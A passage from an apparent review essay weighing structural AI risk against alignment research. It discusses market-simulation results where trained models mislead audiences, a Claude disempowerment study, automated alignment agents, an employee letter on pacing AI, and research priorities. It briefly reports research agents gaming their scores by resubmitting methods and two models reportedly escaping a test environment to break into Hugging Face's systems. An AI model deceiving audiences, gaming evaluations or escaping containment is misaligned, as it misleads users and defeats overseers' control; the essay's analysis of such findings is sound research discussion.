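| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

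Training helped the models win in every case, and misleading content became more common in five of the six. The exception was Llama on social media, which became both more popular and more accurate. Misleading content rose most in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article's figure was at least 78.

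The problem is structural because a seller who refuses to train his model is at a disadvantage. He wins only about 44% of contests against a rival with the trained Llama. He can stay honest and lose customers, or train his model too and accept a slightly higher risk of false claims. If both sellers train, neither gains an advantage and customers read more misleading pitches.

The size of the effect is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

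The 14.0% increase also amounts to only about four more misleading pitches in 1,024, from about 23 to about 27. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and its count for the untrained model alone varied between 18 and 26, so the increase could easily be noise.

El and Zou also repeated everything with a second simulated audience, described only by facts such as age, education and income. The models again learned to win. Populist language in elections rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18.0%. But disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Populism is the most consistent result but also the hardest to call misalignment, and El and Zou accept that it can reflect what people really feel.

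Some of the persuasive skill carried over to real people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. This confirms that the training works, but it doesn't show that people reward falsehood itself. El and Zou acknowledge that the problem might be smaller with real customers, who can look a product up, return it, and warn their friends.

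The simulated market also leaves out much of what shapes a real one, including repeat customers, reputations, courts and sellers who expose each other's lies. It doesn't change the world around it either, for example by making a government dependent on the sellers' taxes. The experiment therefore supports the first step of the structural argument, that competition selects for harmful behaviour without anyone intending harm. It can't show that the steps together lead to a loss of human control.

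El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, which rejected the election material as unsafe. They found no similar barrier for sales or social media. They had already done the election training on open-weight models, which no supplier can block in this way. A rule at one company therefore probably reduces such training somewhat and moves the rest elsewhere.

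A natural next experiment would vary the market's rules. Researchers could fine the simulated seller for each false claim, or let customers remember who had misled them, and measure how large the penalty must be before honesty becomes the better strategy. This would be mechanism design with results in a few days. The few people who rated mechanism design in the 2025 expert survey gave it low marks for importance, but this experiment would take little enough effort to be worth trying.

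In a summary on its research blog, Anthropic reports a related effect in which teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. If that holds up, tests of single models will miss some failures, but researchers can look for those failures with much the same tools they already use.

### Measuring disempowerment in real conversations

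*Who's in Charge?* uses records of how people actually behave, which the market simulation lacks. David Duvenaud, one of its four authors, had called the subject "much less shovel-ready" five months before the paper appeared, but he was not using the shortage of ready projects as an excuse to stay away.

The four researchers were interested in every form of disempowerment, but privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they chose a form they could study that way. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because they usually couldn't see what a user did next, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion or deciding for her whether her partner is a bad person.

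The study covered 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. The software produced only anonymous summaries.

The most common problem was severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Direct signs of harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that users had acted against their own values, often regret over a message Claude had drafted. The paper notes that at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe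 potential to distort the user's view of reality.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

These figures are rough. Claude's grades fell within one level of human graders' in over 95% of cases, but on a four-point scale Claude could still often grade a moderate case as severe, which matters because severe cases are so rare. The sample covers one company's users during one week. The count of actual harm is probably too low because it leaves out users who regretted Claude's advice but never came back to say so. Among conversations that users had rated, the researchers also saw an increase between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

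The most structural result is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users who had taken on a distorted belief also rated the conversation above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Only those who showed signs of regret rated it lower. A company that trained its model directly on such ratings would therefore reward it for misleading people, much as El and Zou's audiences did. This is the first step in the scenario Davidson constructed against his own view, where customers prefer AI that flatters them.

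But companies don't have to train on raw ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Preference models score possible answers during training. On 360 invented conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. So Anthropic's training had removed most of the reward for such answers without adding a penalty.

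Empowerment, as the study defines it, is also quite different from influence. The former dispatcher in the haulage story may understand exactly why he lost his job, judge the situation by his own values and vote for the party that wants to limit automation. By the study's definition he is fully empowered, even if the government ignores the vote. The paper itself distinguishes what it measures from gradual disempowerment, which it describes as more permanent, structural and pervasive. People could score perfectly on this measure and still lose control of their society. Real elections are also possible in a society where people are badly misled.

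Researchers cannot run controlled experiments on whole societies. They could compare countries that automate at different speeds and track, for example, whether governments become less responsive to voters as taxes on wages provide less of their revenue. But this would take years, and it would be hard to separate the effects of AI from other differences between countries.

Alignment researchers have a version of this problem too. They test small deceptions in present models because nobody can safely observe a real takeover, and they hope that the small failures resemble the large one. But the dangerous system will probably be a descendant of the one they are testing, so they can repeat each test on every new model. A simulated audience of twenty people does not develop into a national economy through successive versions that researchers can test. Poor feedback is therefore a real objection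 to structural research on whole societies, but a weak one to work on the separate steps, which El and Zou studied with two small models.

### The easiest work to measure is the easiest to automate

Clear feedback helps AI agents doing research as much as it helps human researchers, which may change who should do the measurable work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (March 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) extends the idea to scalable oversight, using a measurable substitute problem in which a strong model is trained with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

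The most detailed test so far is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which the company's blog carries under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open-weight models, including deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model, received a score and posted the result where the other agents could see it.

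The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved on all of them. Another Claude model checked each method's code for cheating, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

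For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their performance.

The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The human participants submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts get lucky. Anthropic says it does not treat this as a direct comparison. One of the company's charts also exaggerates the difference. It shows automated methods closing 85% of the gap on deception and human methods closing 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals.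 Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid their human participants $150. Even if skilled people with time to revise their ideas would match the agents, few organisations will keep paying them. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to search for promising methods, and people to refine the best of them.

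This weakens the feedback argument for an individual choosing a topic. If she picked sycophancy because one more person could make steady, visible progress there, an agent can now make much of that progress for less money. Her judgement is more useful on problems where nobody has yet decided what to measure, and structural risk has plenty of those. Someone who holds the argument for principled reasons should now be less attached to benchmark work than she was in 2024.

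The hardest parts of alignment also lack good measures, so this argument doesn't show that she should move to structural risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much important alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are difficult to supervise. Automated researchers could produce convincing work on these tasks with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then trust a system they had failed to align. If so, alignment needs careful human researchers for the work that agents do badly. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to fuzzy tasks. Even with clear scores, their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier result.

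Automation might also make the streetlight problem worse. Agents need a benchmark to work against, and once someone builds one, they can try hundreds of methods on it in two days. Measured problems would then improve quickly while unmeasured ones stayed where they were, and a company could mistake that progress for safety. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern about failures that appear only over days of work, where they fear alignment will progress more slowly than capability.

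Benchmarks for structural problems would let agents make some progress on those too. El and Zou's simulated market already has most of what an agent needs, including a score for winning and a score for misleading people. An agent could probably find a way to train a model that wins almost as often and misleads people less. But a seller would still have to choose that model over one that wins slightly more.

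## Is structural risk a job for policy rather than technical research?

A seller will pick the more honest model if the law makes lying expensive, and passing such a law is a legislator's job. A court can fine the seller for a false claim without knowing how the model works. The same reasoning can apply to structural risk as a whole. Few people have the skills for machine learning research, and institutions change through law and politics, so researchers and policymakers should each do what they do best. Christiano took a similar view in his 2020 exchange with Critch.

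The argument can hold even if researchers are good at policy, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a machine learning researcher could produce either ten useful alignment results or four useful policy proposals in a year, while a lawyer could produce one result or three proposals. The researcher is better at both jobs. But if she does alignment and the lawyer does policy, they produce ten results and three proposals. If they swap, they gain one proposal and lose nine results.

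That calculation assumes that someone is paying a lawyer to work on the problem. If nobody is, the researcher's ten results come with no proposals at all. It also assumes that the two kinds of work are separate, although a proposal may be useless until an engineer builds a way to enforce it. The ten results may also be worth less than they were, since AI agents can now find some of them cheaply.

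### What Google DeepMind leaves out

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the fullest first-hand account of the division of labour between policy and technical research. Their longer definition, which adds to the one in the first section, says that structural harms are harms that no human or AI system intends, and that their causes extend over so long a period that in principle people have plenty of time to counteract them. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, a gradual loss of political and economic control, and surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable. They add that some of these may not be severe enough for a paper about severe harm.

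They doubt that any single technical solution would deal with most of these problems, and think society may need a broad political discussion to decide what would count as a solution. That seems right for AI companions, because a company that sells them shouldn't decide how much friendship people ought to have with machines.

Their account of misalignment suggests a better reason. They attribute misalignment to the model and its training, so researchers can in principle detect it by examining the model. To judge a structural risk, researchers would have to look at the world around the model. Inspecting a haulage company's routing system would not reveal that the treasury now depends on haulage profits. Machine learning researchers are trained to inspect and change models, which gives them a much greater advantage on misalignment than on structural risk.

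The race between AI developers fits this scheme badly because it doesn't leave plenty of time. Shah and colleagues discuss it separately, under governance. They warn that one careless developer racing ahead could make everyone else's restraint pointless, but they leave that problem out too because one company can't solve it alone. Preventing misuse, which they do cover, also depends on other companies, since a criminal can switch to whichever company has the weakest safeguards.

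They also call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work they describe, so putting structural risk second in their own research doesn't mean they consider it less important. But they leave approaches to structural risk for "future work" without naming anyone to do it, so the division of labour is incomplete.

### Is anyone doing the policy work?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and others, said that governance researchers had concentrated on much the same scenarios as technical researchers, working on frameworks and norms for testing models for autonomy, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. It argued that gradual disempowerment called for substantially different policies, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. If this was right, alignment researchers who left the problem to policy researchers were leaving it to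 people who were mostly working on other risks.

Forethought now has researchers who study power concentration and others who worry about gradual disempowerment, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* makes a specific proposal for the tax problem. Nobody seems to have counted the policy researchers in this area, because Arb Research left policy out of its census. The best indication that there are still few of them is the call at the February 2026 summit for much more attention to risks from aligned AI.

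Policy researchers have done much more about the race between developers, especially since the summer of 2026, when employees of the competing companies publicly asked for help.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement saying that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need to buy time, they wrote, but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement's website, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

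The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said many of those he had spoken to didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

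The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 were anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. Recruiters and sales staff signed too, so the list isn't a poll of researchers.

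Many alignment researchers did sign, however, including at least 11 of the 30 people who wrote the Google DeepMind paper. Among them were Rohin Shah, its first author, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. They had left the race out of their technical plan in 2025 and were now asking a government to address it, which is consistent with their earlier statement that governance is as important as their own work.

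Signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to changing jobs. Some of the 70 comments in the saved copy suggest that alignment researchers saw the race mainly as an obstacle to their research. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and will eventually hit problems that need more time. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety and alignment at Google, wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Both wanted a slowdown to be possible so that they could finish their own work. A project manager at Meta went further and called the matter "fundamentally a coordination problem, not a knowledge problem", which would leave researchers with little to contribute.

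Other signatories saw a need for research. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that a system for pacing AI has to be researched, tested and built before anyone needs it, and should rest on rigorous measurements of risk. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The request covers both technical and political tools. The signatories were therefore publicly advocating a research programme, though they did not promise to carry it out.

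The wording also limits what we can infer from a signature about a researcher's views. Mowshowitz thinks it is deliberately ambiguous, so that people could sign without agreeing on what the danger was. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "security measures" would make readers think ordinary techniques could handle self-improving AI. The statement is about speed, and its signatories don't ask for anything to protect wages, votes or the tax revenue that ties governments to their citizens. Someone could support all of it and still think gradual disempowerment is far-fetched.

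A slowdown could worsen another structural risk. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed, but warned in his comment that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands, so he wanted work on better mechanisms to start early.

### What happened to the request

Policy researchers responded within days. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, spent most of a week drafting ideas for US regulation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published them on 5 August in *How to pace the US frontier*. They said the ideas were rough and hoped to have a better-tested proposal within months. They also said they were concentrating on existential risk, so their interest in the race was close to that of the alignment researchers who had signed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions related work at Carnegie and Forethought. An alignment researcher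 can therefore reasonably say that others are doing the policy research on this subject.

Politicians have been less willing. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called on the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter available from the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought such coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Five weeks earlier, the employees had asked the government for help because their companies couldn't coordinate alone, but these lawmakers left the task to the companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had meanwhile told reporters that OpenAI had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and had helped to shape the employees' wording.

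Federal law faces a simpler obstacle, the president's veto. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing AI and to any binding AI regulation. By the count in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that every Democrat supported would still need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin expects narrower measures to be easier, and he thinks large majorities in both parties might support whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

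This shortage of votes can support either side of the argument. It might mean that AI policy needs more talented people, including some who now do alignment research. But if the obstacle is a president's veto, one more researcher writing proposals won't remove it, and she may as well return to technical research.

### Remedies that need engineers

Some policies can't work until someone builds the tools they depend on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research that makes models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, which includes safety. Companies would then have to move computing power from capabilities research to other uses. Larsen and Dean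 roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

A lawyer can draft that rule, but the auditor has to tell safety research from capability research. Suppose a company trains a model to follow complicated instructions more reliably. The team may sincerely call this alignment research, and customers will pay more for the result. If the auditor accepts the label, the company can count much of its capability work as safety research without changing the work. Few people besides alignment researchers could write a definition that prevents this, or notice when a company is stretching it.

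Agreements between countries also need tools for verifying compliance. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, said in an interview for Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that he expects a deadly AI incident to bring the American and Chinese leaders to negotiate, but that the United States doesn't have the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

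How urgent this is depends on whether the United States could slow down alone. The ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy and learn from American work. Slower American progress would therefore give them less to learn from. Lifland and colleagues make a similar argument. If they are right, a government could begin with ordinary domestic regulation and leave the hardest verification problem for later, though it would still need the auditor.

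Agents that represent their users are another remedy that needs both policy and technical work. A parliament could require an AI assistant to put its user's interests first, much as the law requires of a lawyer. But the former dispatcher who asks his assistant for career advice can't tell whether it is steering him towards its maker's business partners. A regulator could find out by asking it thousands of invented questions, half of them involving a conflict between the maker's interests and the user's, and comparing the answers. Alignment researchers already build tests like this for sycophancy, and Shah and colleagues probably meant something similar when they said that alignment methods could help regulators. Whose interests the law should protect would still be a political choice.

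Kulveit and his co-authors also want researchers to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Economists already have one crude measure, workers' share of US GDP. It has stayed around 60% for over a century, so a steep fall would be a warning. But people can lose influence while staying comfortable, and government payments that replaced lost wages could make the problem look smaller than it was.

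A better measure would be based on decisions. Two haulage companies might both report that a person approves every route, but the dispatcher at one spends two minutes on each route and changes one in twenty, while the dispatcher at the other spends three seconds and changes one in two thousand. The second company may just have better software, so an investigator would have to slip some bad routes into the queue and count how many the dispatcher catches. Researchers who study how people supervise AI systems already have most of the skills for this experiment, and could repeat it in accounting or insurance.

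Some remedies for structural risk still don't require alignment research. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that an employer who hires a person has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, but has few comparable obligations when using AI. A parliament could narrow that gap without help from machine learning researchers. Monitoring chips in a data centre is technical work, but it needs hardware engineers more than alignment researchers. Alignment researchers are needed for tasks that involve judging what a model is doing and for whom.

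### Would technical researchers be good at it?

Irving and Askell (2019), two researchers at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that machine learning researchers were poorly equipped for part of alignment itself. They were interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges which was more truthful and useful. In their example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One system suggests Bali, and the other objects that her passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge ends up with a better answer than she could have found on her own.

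But a judge who likes having her prejudices confirmed will reward the system that confirms them, and debate will then make her judgement worse. Whether the method works depends on how people reason. Irving and Askell wanted to study this through experiments in which people played the AI systems, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for better models. They thought these experiments required more than a background in machine learning, and called for specialists in fields such as psychology, economics, political science and law.

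This supports the division of labour up to a point. Machine learning researchers who need help to run an experiment on one judge are unlikely to be good at redesigning a tax system. But Irving and Askell recommended close collaboration, rather than leaving the human side to social scientists. They also focused mainly on the values of one person rather than a group, because one person is already hard enough. So even while calling for social scientists, they put the social problem second, for much the same reason that alignment researchers give today.

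When Irving and Askell announced the paper on OpenAI's website, they said the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. The question they raised was still open six years later. In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for supervising very capable models, which includes a version of debate, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. They suggest researchers could model and correct these biases if they cause problems in practice. Most respondents to the 2025 expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues still came from machine learning or computer science, though the survey left out governance research.

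An alignment researcher who doubts her political judgement can still help with structural problems by working with someone whose judgement is better. She could write a test for auditors to check whether a training run is really safety research, and a lawyer could tell her which definitions a company's lawyers would get around.

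## What do AI companies, funders and training programmes reward?

AI companies and a few grant-makers pay for much of technical safety research, so their preferences influence which subjects researchers take up. A researcher who wants to write a test for auditors, for example, needs a salary while she does it.

### What the companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers, put each in the category that fitted it best, and asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. The table's last column summarises their view of whether the research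 would also improve the company's products.

| Research area | Papers | Share | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Yes, it makes chatbots much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirectly, by helping engineers understand their models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Yes, customers could use AI where mistakes are costly |
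| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Somewhat, since tests can show how to improve a model |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Possibly the reverse, since it may limit what agents can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Yes, it makes answers more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Very little |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | 1% | Very little |
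| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Yes, because agents will have to deal with one another |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | Only by letting companies deploy more systems |

The study could not have counted most structural work, because Delaney and colleagues looked only for research that makes AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued in 2019 that these two categories were too narrow. Delaney and colleagues treated research on the contexts in which AI operates as a separate subject, so their result of zero for multi-agent safety is the closest they came to measuring structural research.

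Delaney and colleagues considered two incentives besides usefulness. A company with a good reputation for safety attracts customers and skilled staff, and avoids the embarrassment of a public failure. Safety research can also help it comply with regulations, such as a rule that AI must be able to explain its decisions. Training on human feedback serves all three incentives. It began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Even among methods of this kind, they expected companies to prefer those that produce results soon over speculative ones such as debate.

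Interpretability is harder to explain this way, because customers hardly notice it and its commercial benefits are uncertain. Delaney and colleagues thought it might help with recruitment, or might reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which produced most of the papers.

Of the three incentives, only usefulness clearly favours research on multi-agent safety. It is obvious which company is responsible when a single chatbot threatens a user, but when systems from different companies interact badly, it may be impossible to say who is to blame, so no company's reputation is at much risk. Interactions between trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Unclear responsibility also makes regulations difficult to write, so companies have no rule to prepare for. Companies might also have to test their systems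 together, and they may fear that this would break competition law or reveal trade secrets.

In the haulage example, newspapers won't blame the maker of the dispatching system for the treasury's dependence on haulage profits, and no law requires the maker to consider that dependence. Usefulness to the customer also counts against the research, because the customer is paying to replace its dispatchers, not to keep them involved in decisions.

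Delaney and colleagues warned that their count of zero understates companies' work. DeepMind had already developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among several AI agents. The search missed this and similar work for reasons such as the first author working elsewhere or the title lacking the right search terms. DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and Dario Amodei and Allan Dafoe sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports research on how AI systems cooperate. The count also leaves out unpublished work. Companies might not publish research because it could help attackers or competitors, or because nobody wanted to write the paper.

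### What they have published since

Delaney and colleagues also predicted which neglected areas would grow, and their prediction about control was good. Control research looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned. By their analysis, it offered companies almost no benefit in reputation or regulatory compliance, and its only practical use to them was a chance to deploy more systems. But they thought companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. In its 2025 review, Arb Research lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those working on control, along with Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

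Their predictions were less accurate for research on models deliberately built to misbehave. They expected this work to remain unattractive to companies because it might alarm the public and create legal liability for a company that knew how its products could fail, although they thought Anthropic might continue anyway. In 2025 Anthropic tested lie detectors on a set of dishonest models, and OpenAI studied how misalignment generalises from training. Researchers inside companies can evidently pursue subjects with little commercial value if enough of them think the danger is real, so it is harder to blame the shortage of structural work on profit alone.

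Most of the 2025 papers that Arb Research lists under the three companies are still about single models, but there are signs of change. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot exercise, so companies can cooperate on safety tests when they want to. Meta published research on training agents to collaborate for safety. At Google DeepMind, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues wrote about economies of AI agents, and Joel Leibo, who led the first Melting Pot paper, has written about how AI should fit into societies whose members disagree.

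Anthropic's finding that teams of agents can be less aligned than individual agents is another sign of which risks companies have reason to study. A company that runs a team of its own agents is clearly responsible if the team misbehaves, so companies will probably study these teams first. They have less reason to study what happens when one company's agents interact with another's, and still less to study what happens to the people the agents replace.

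### Do universities choose differently?

If commercial incentives explain what companies neglect, researchers without a product to sell should neglect it less. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help classify 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability.

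Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid studying the harms their products cause after release. Companies have records of how people use their systems, which outside researchers seldom see. A company that published evidence that its chatbot misleads people could lose customers, attract regulators and help the people suing it. Character.ai, for example, faces lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues therefore think it is economically rational for companies to keep the records private. They want independent researchers to have access, with legal protection for companies that share.

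To measure the gap, they searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight risky uses or effects of AI. Only 67 company papers and 217 university papers matched, about 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI papers. They divided the credit for papers written with other institutions, so the counts are rounded. The table gives rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies.

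| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
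| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest differences between companies and universities fit the idea that companies favour research that improves their products. Companies published at twice the universities' rate on accuracy, which every customer wants, but at about a third of the universities' rate on misinformation, which often harms people other than the customers who pay for the model.

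But universities publish on how AI influences people's behaviour, including sycophancy and persuasion, about as rarely as companies do, even though they don't sell chatbots. This is the subject closest to disempowerment. Lack of access to company data may explain some of the similarity. Universities may also be following the companies, whose papers received 78 citations on average, compared with 22 for university papers. Strauss and colleagues offer a second explanation, the influence of ideas about existential risk, which is part of the field's history.

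The keyword search was crude and would miss a paper on people's attachment to AI companions unless the paper used one of the chosen words, such as "addictive". The finance category includes any paper that mentions finance, and only 18% of those were about safety. Strauss and colleagues also had incomplete records for some companies. Their database contained no Anthropic papers, so they added those from Anthropic's website, but they did not collect papers from Meta's website. Google DeepMind published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it was holding research back from competitors, so the published record may have become a poorer guide to what its researchers study.

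Companies don't neglect safety in general. Safety and reliability made up 16% of their generative AI papers, compared with 12% of universities'. Much research on products in use doesn't concern structural risk, because problems such as copyright violations have an obvious culprit. But studying how people gradually hand decisions over to AI requires the same records of product use. *Who's in Charge?* relied on them, and its finding about which conversations users liked was not one a company would publish as marketing. So companies sometimes allow such research, but they decide when.

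### Kulveit's argument

Jan Kulveit suggests that researchers at the leading AI companies have institutional reasons not to dwell on what their success would lead to, and that people have built their careers and grants around other risks.

Ordinary alignment research fits an AI company's plans because correcting a model's faults makes the product better. If a researcher finds that a model deceives its users, the company will want to correct this. A researcher who worries about gradual disempowerment thinks people may lose influence because the product works and the company succeeds. Nobody in the company can correct that as a fault in the model, and her manager may reasonably ask what she expects the company to do about it.

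Alignment researchers can thus severely criticise their employer's models without questioning the company's purpose. This makes Kulveit's argument more plausible than the simple claim that companies silence their critics, which is hard to reconcile with what those companies publish.

Some company researchers do discuss what success would lead to, which is evidence against his view. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so briefly before putting the subject out of scope. The employees' statement on pacing AI could cost their companies money, but it doesn't discuss whether people would still have any influence if everything went right.

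David Duvenaud's career fits Kulveit's account but doesn't prove it. He co-wrote Anthropic papers on sycophancy and on models that tamper with their own rewards, and later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. His interests may have changed because he was no longer working on a company's problems, or because he had become convinced that the new subject mattered more.

Kulveit has an incentive too, because he works on gradual disempowerment and would benefit if funders took it more seriously. His incentive and Shah's salary from Google are reasons to check their premises more carefully, but they don't make either researcher wrong. The earlier arguments about tractability and timing still have to be judged on their merits.

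### What funders ask for

Grant-makers have no chatbot to sell, so their choices help to separate commercial pressure from other influences. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy, a major philanthropic funder of AI safety, has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It listed 21 research areas for which it wanted proposals:

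- five on attacking AI systems to expose their weaknesses, and on defending them
- five on sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends to be aligned
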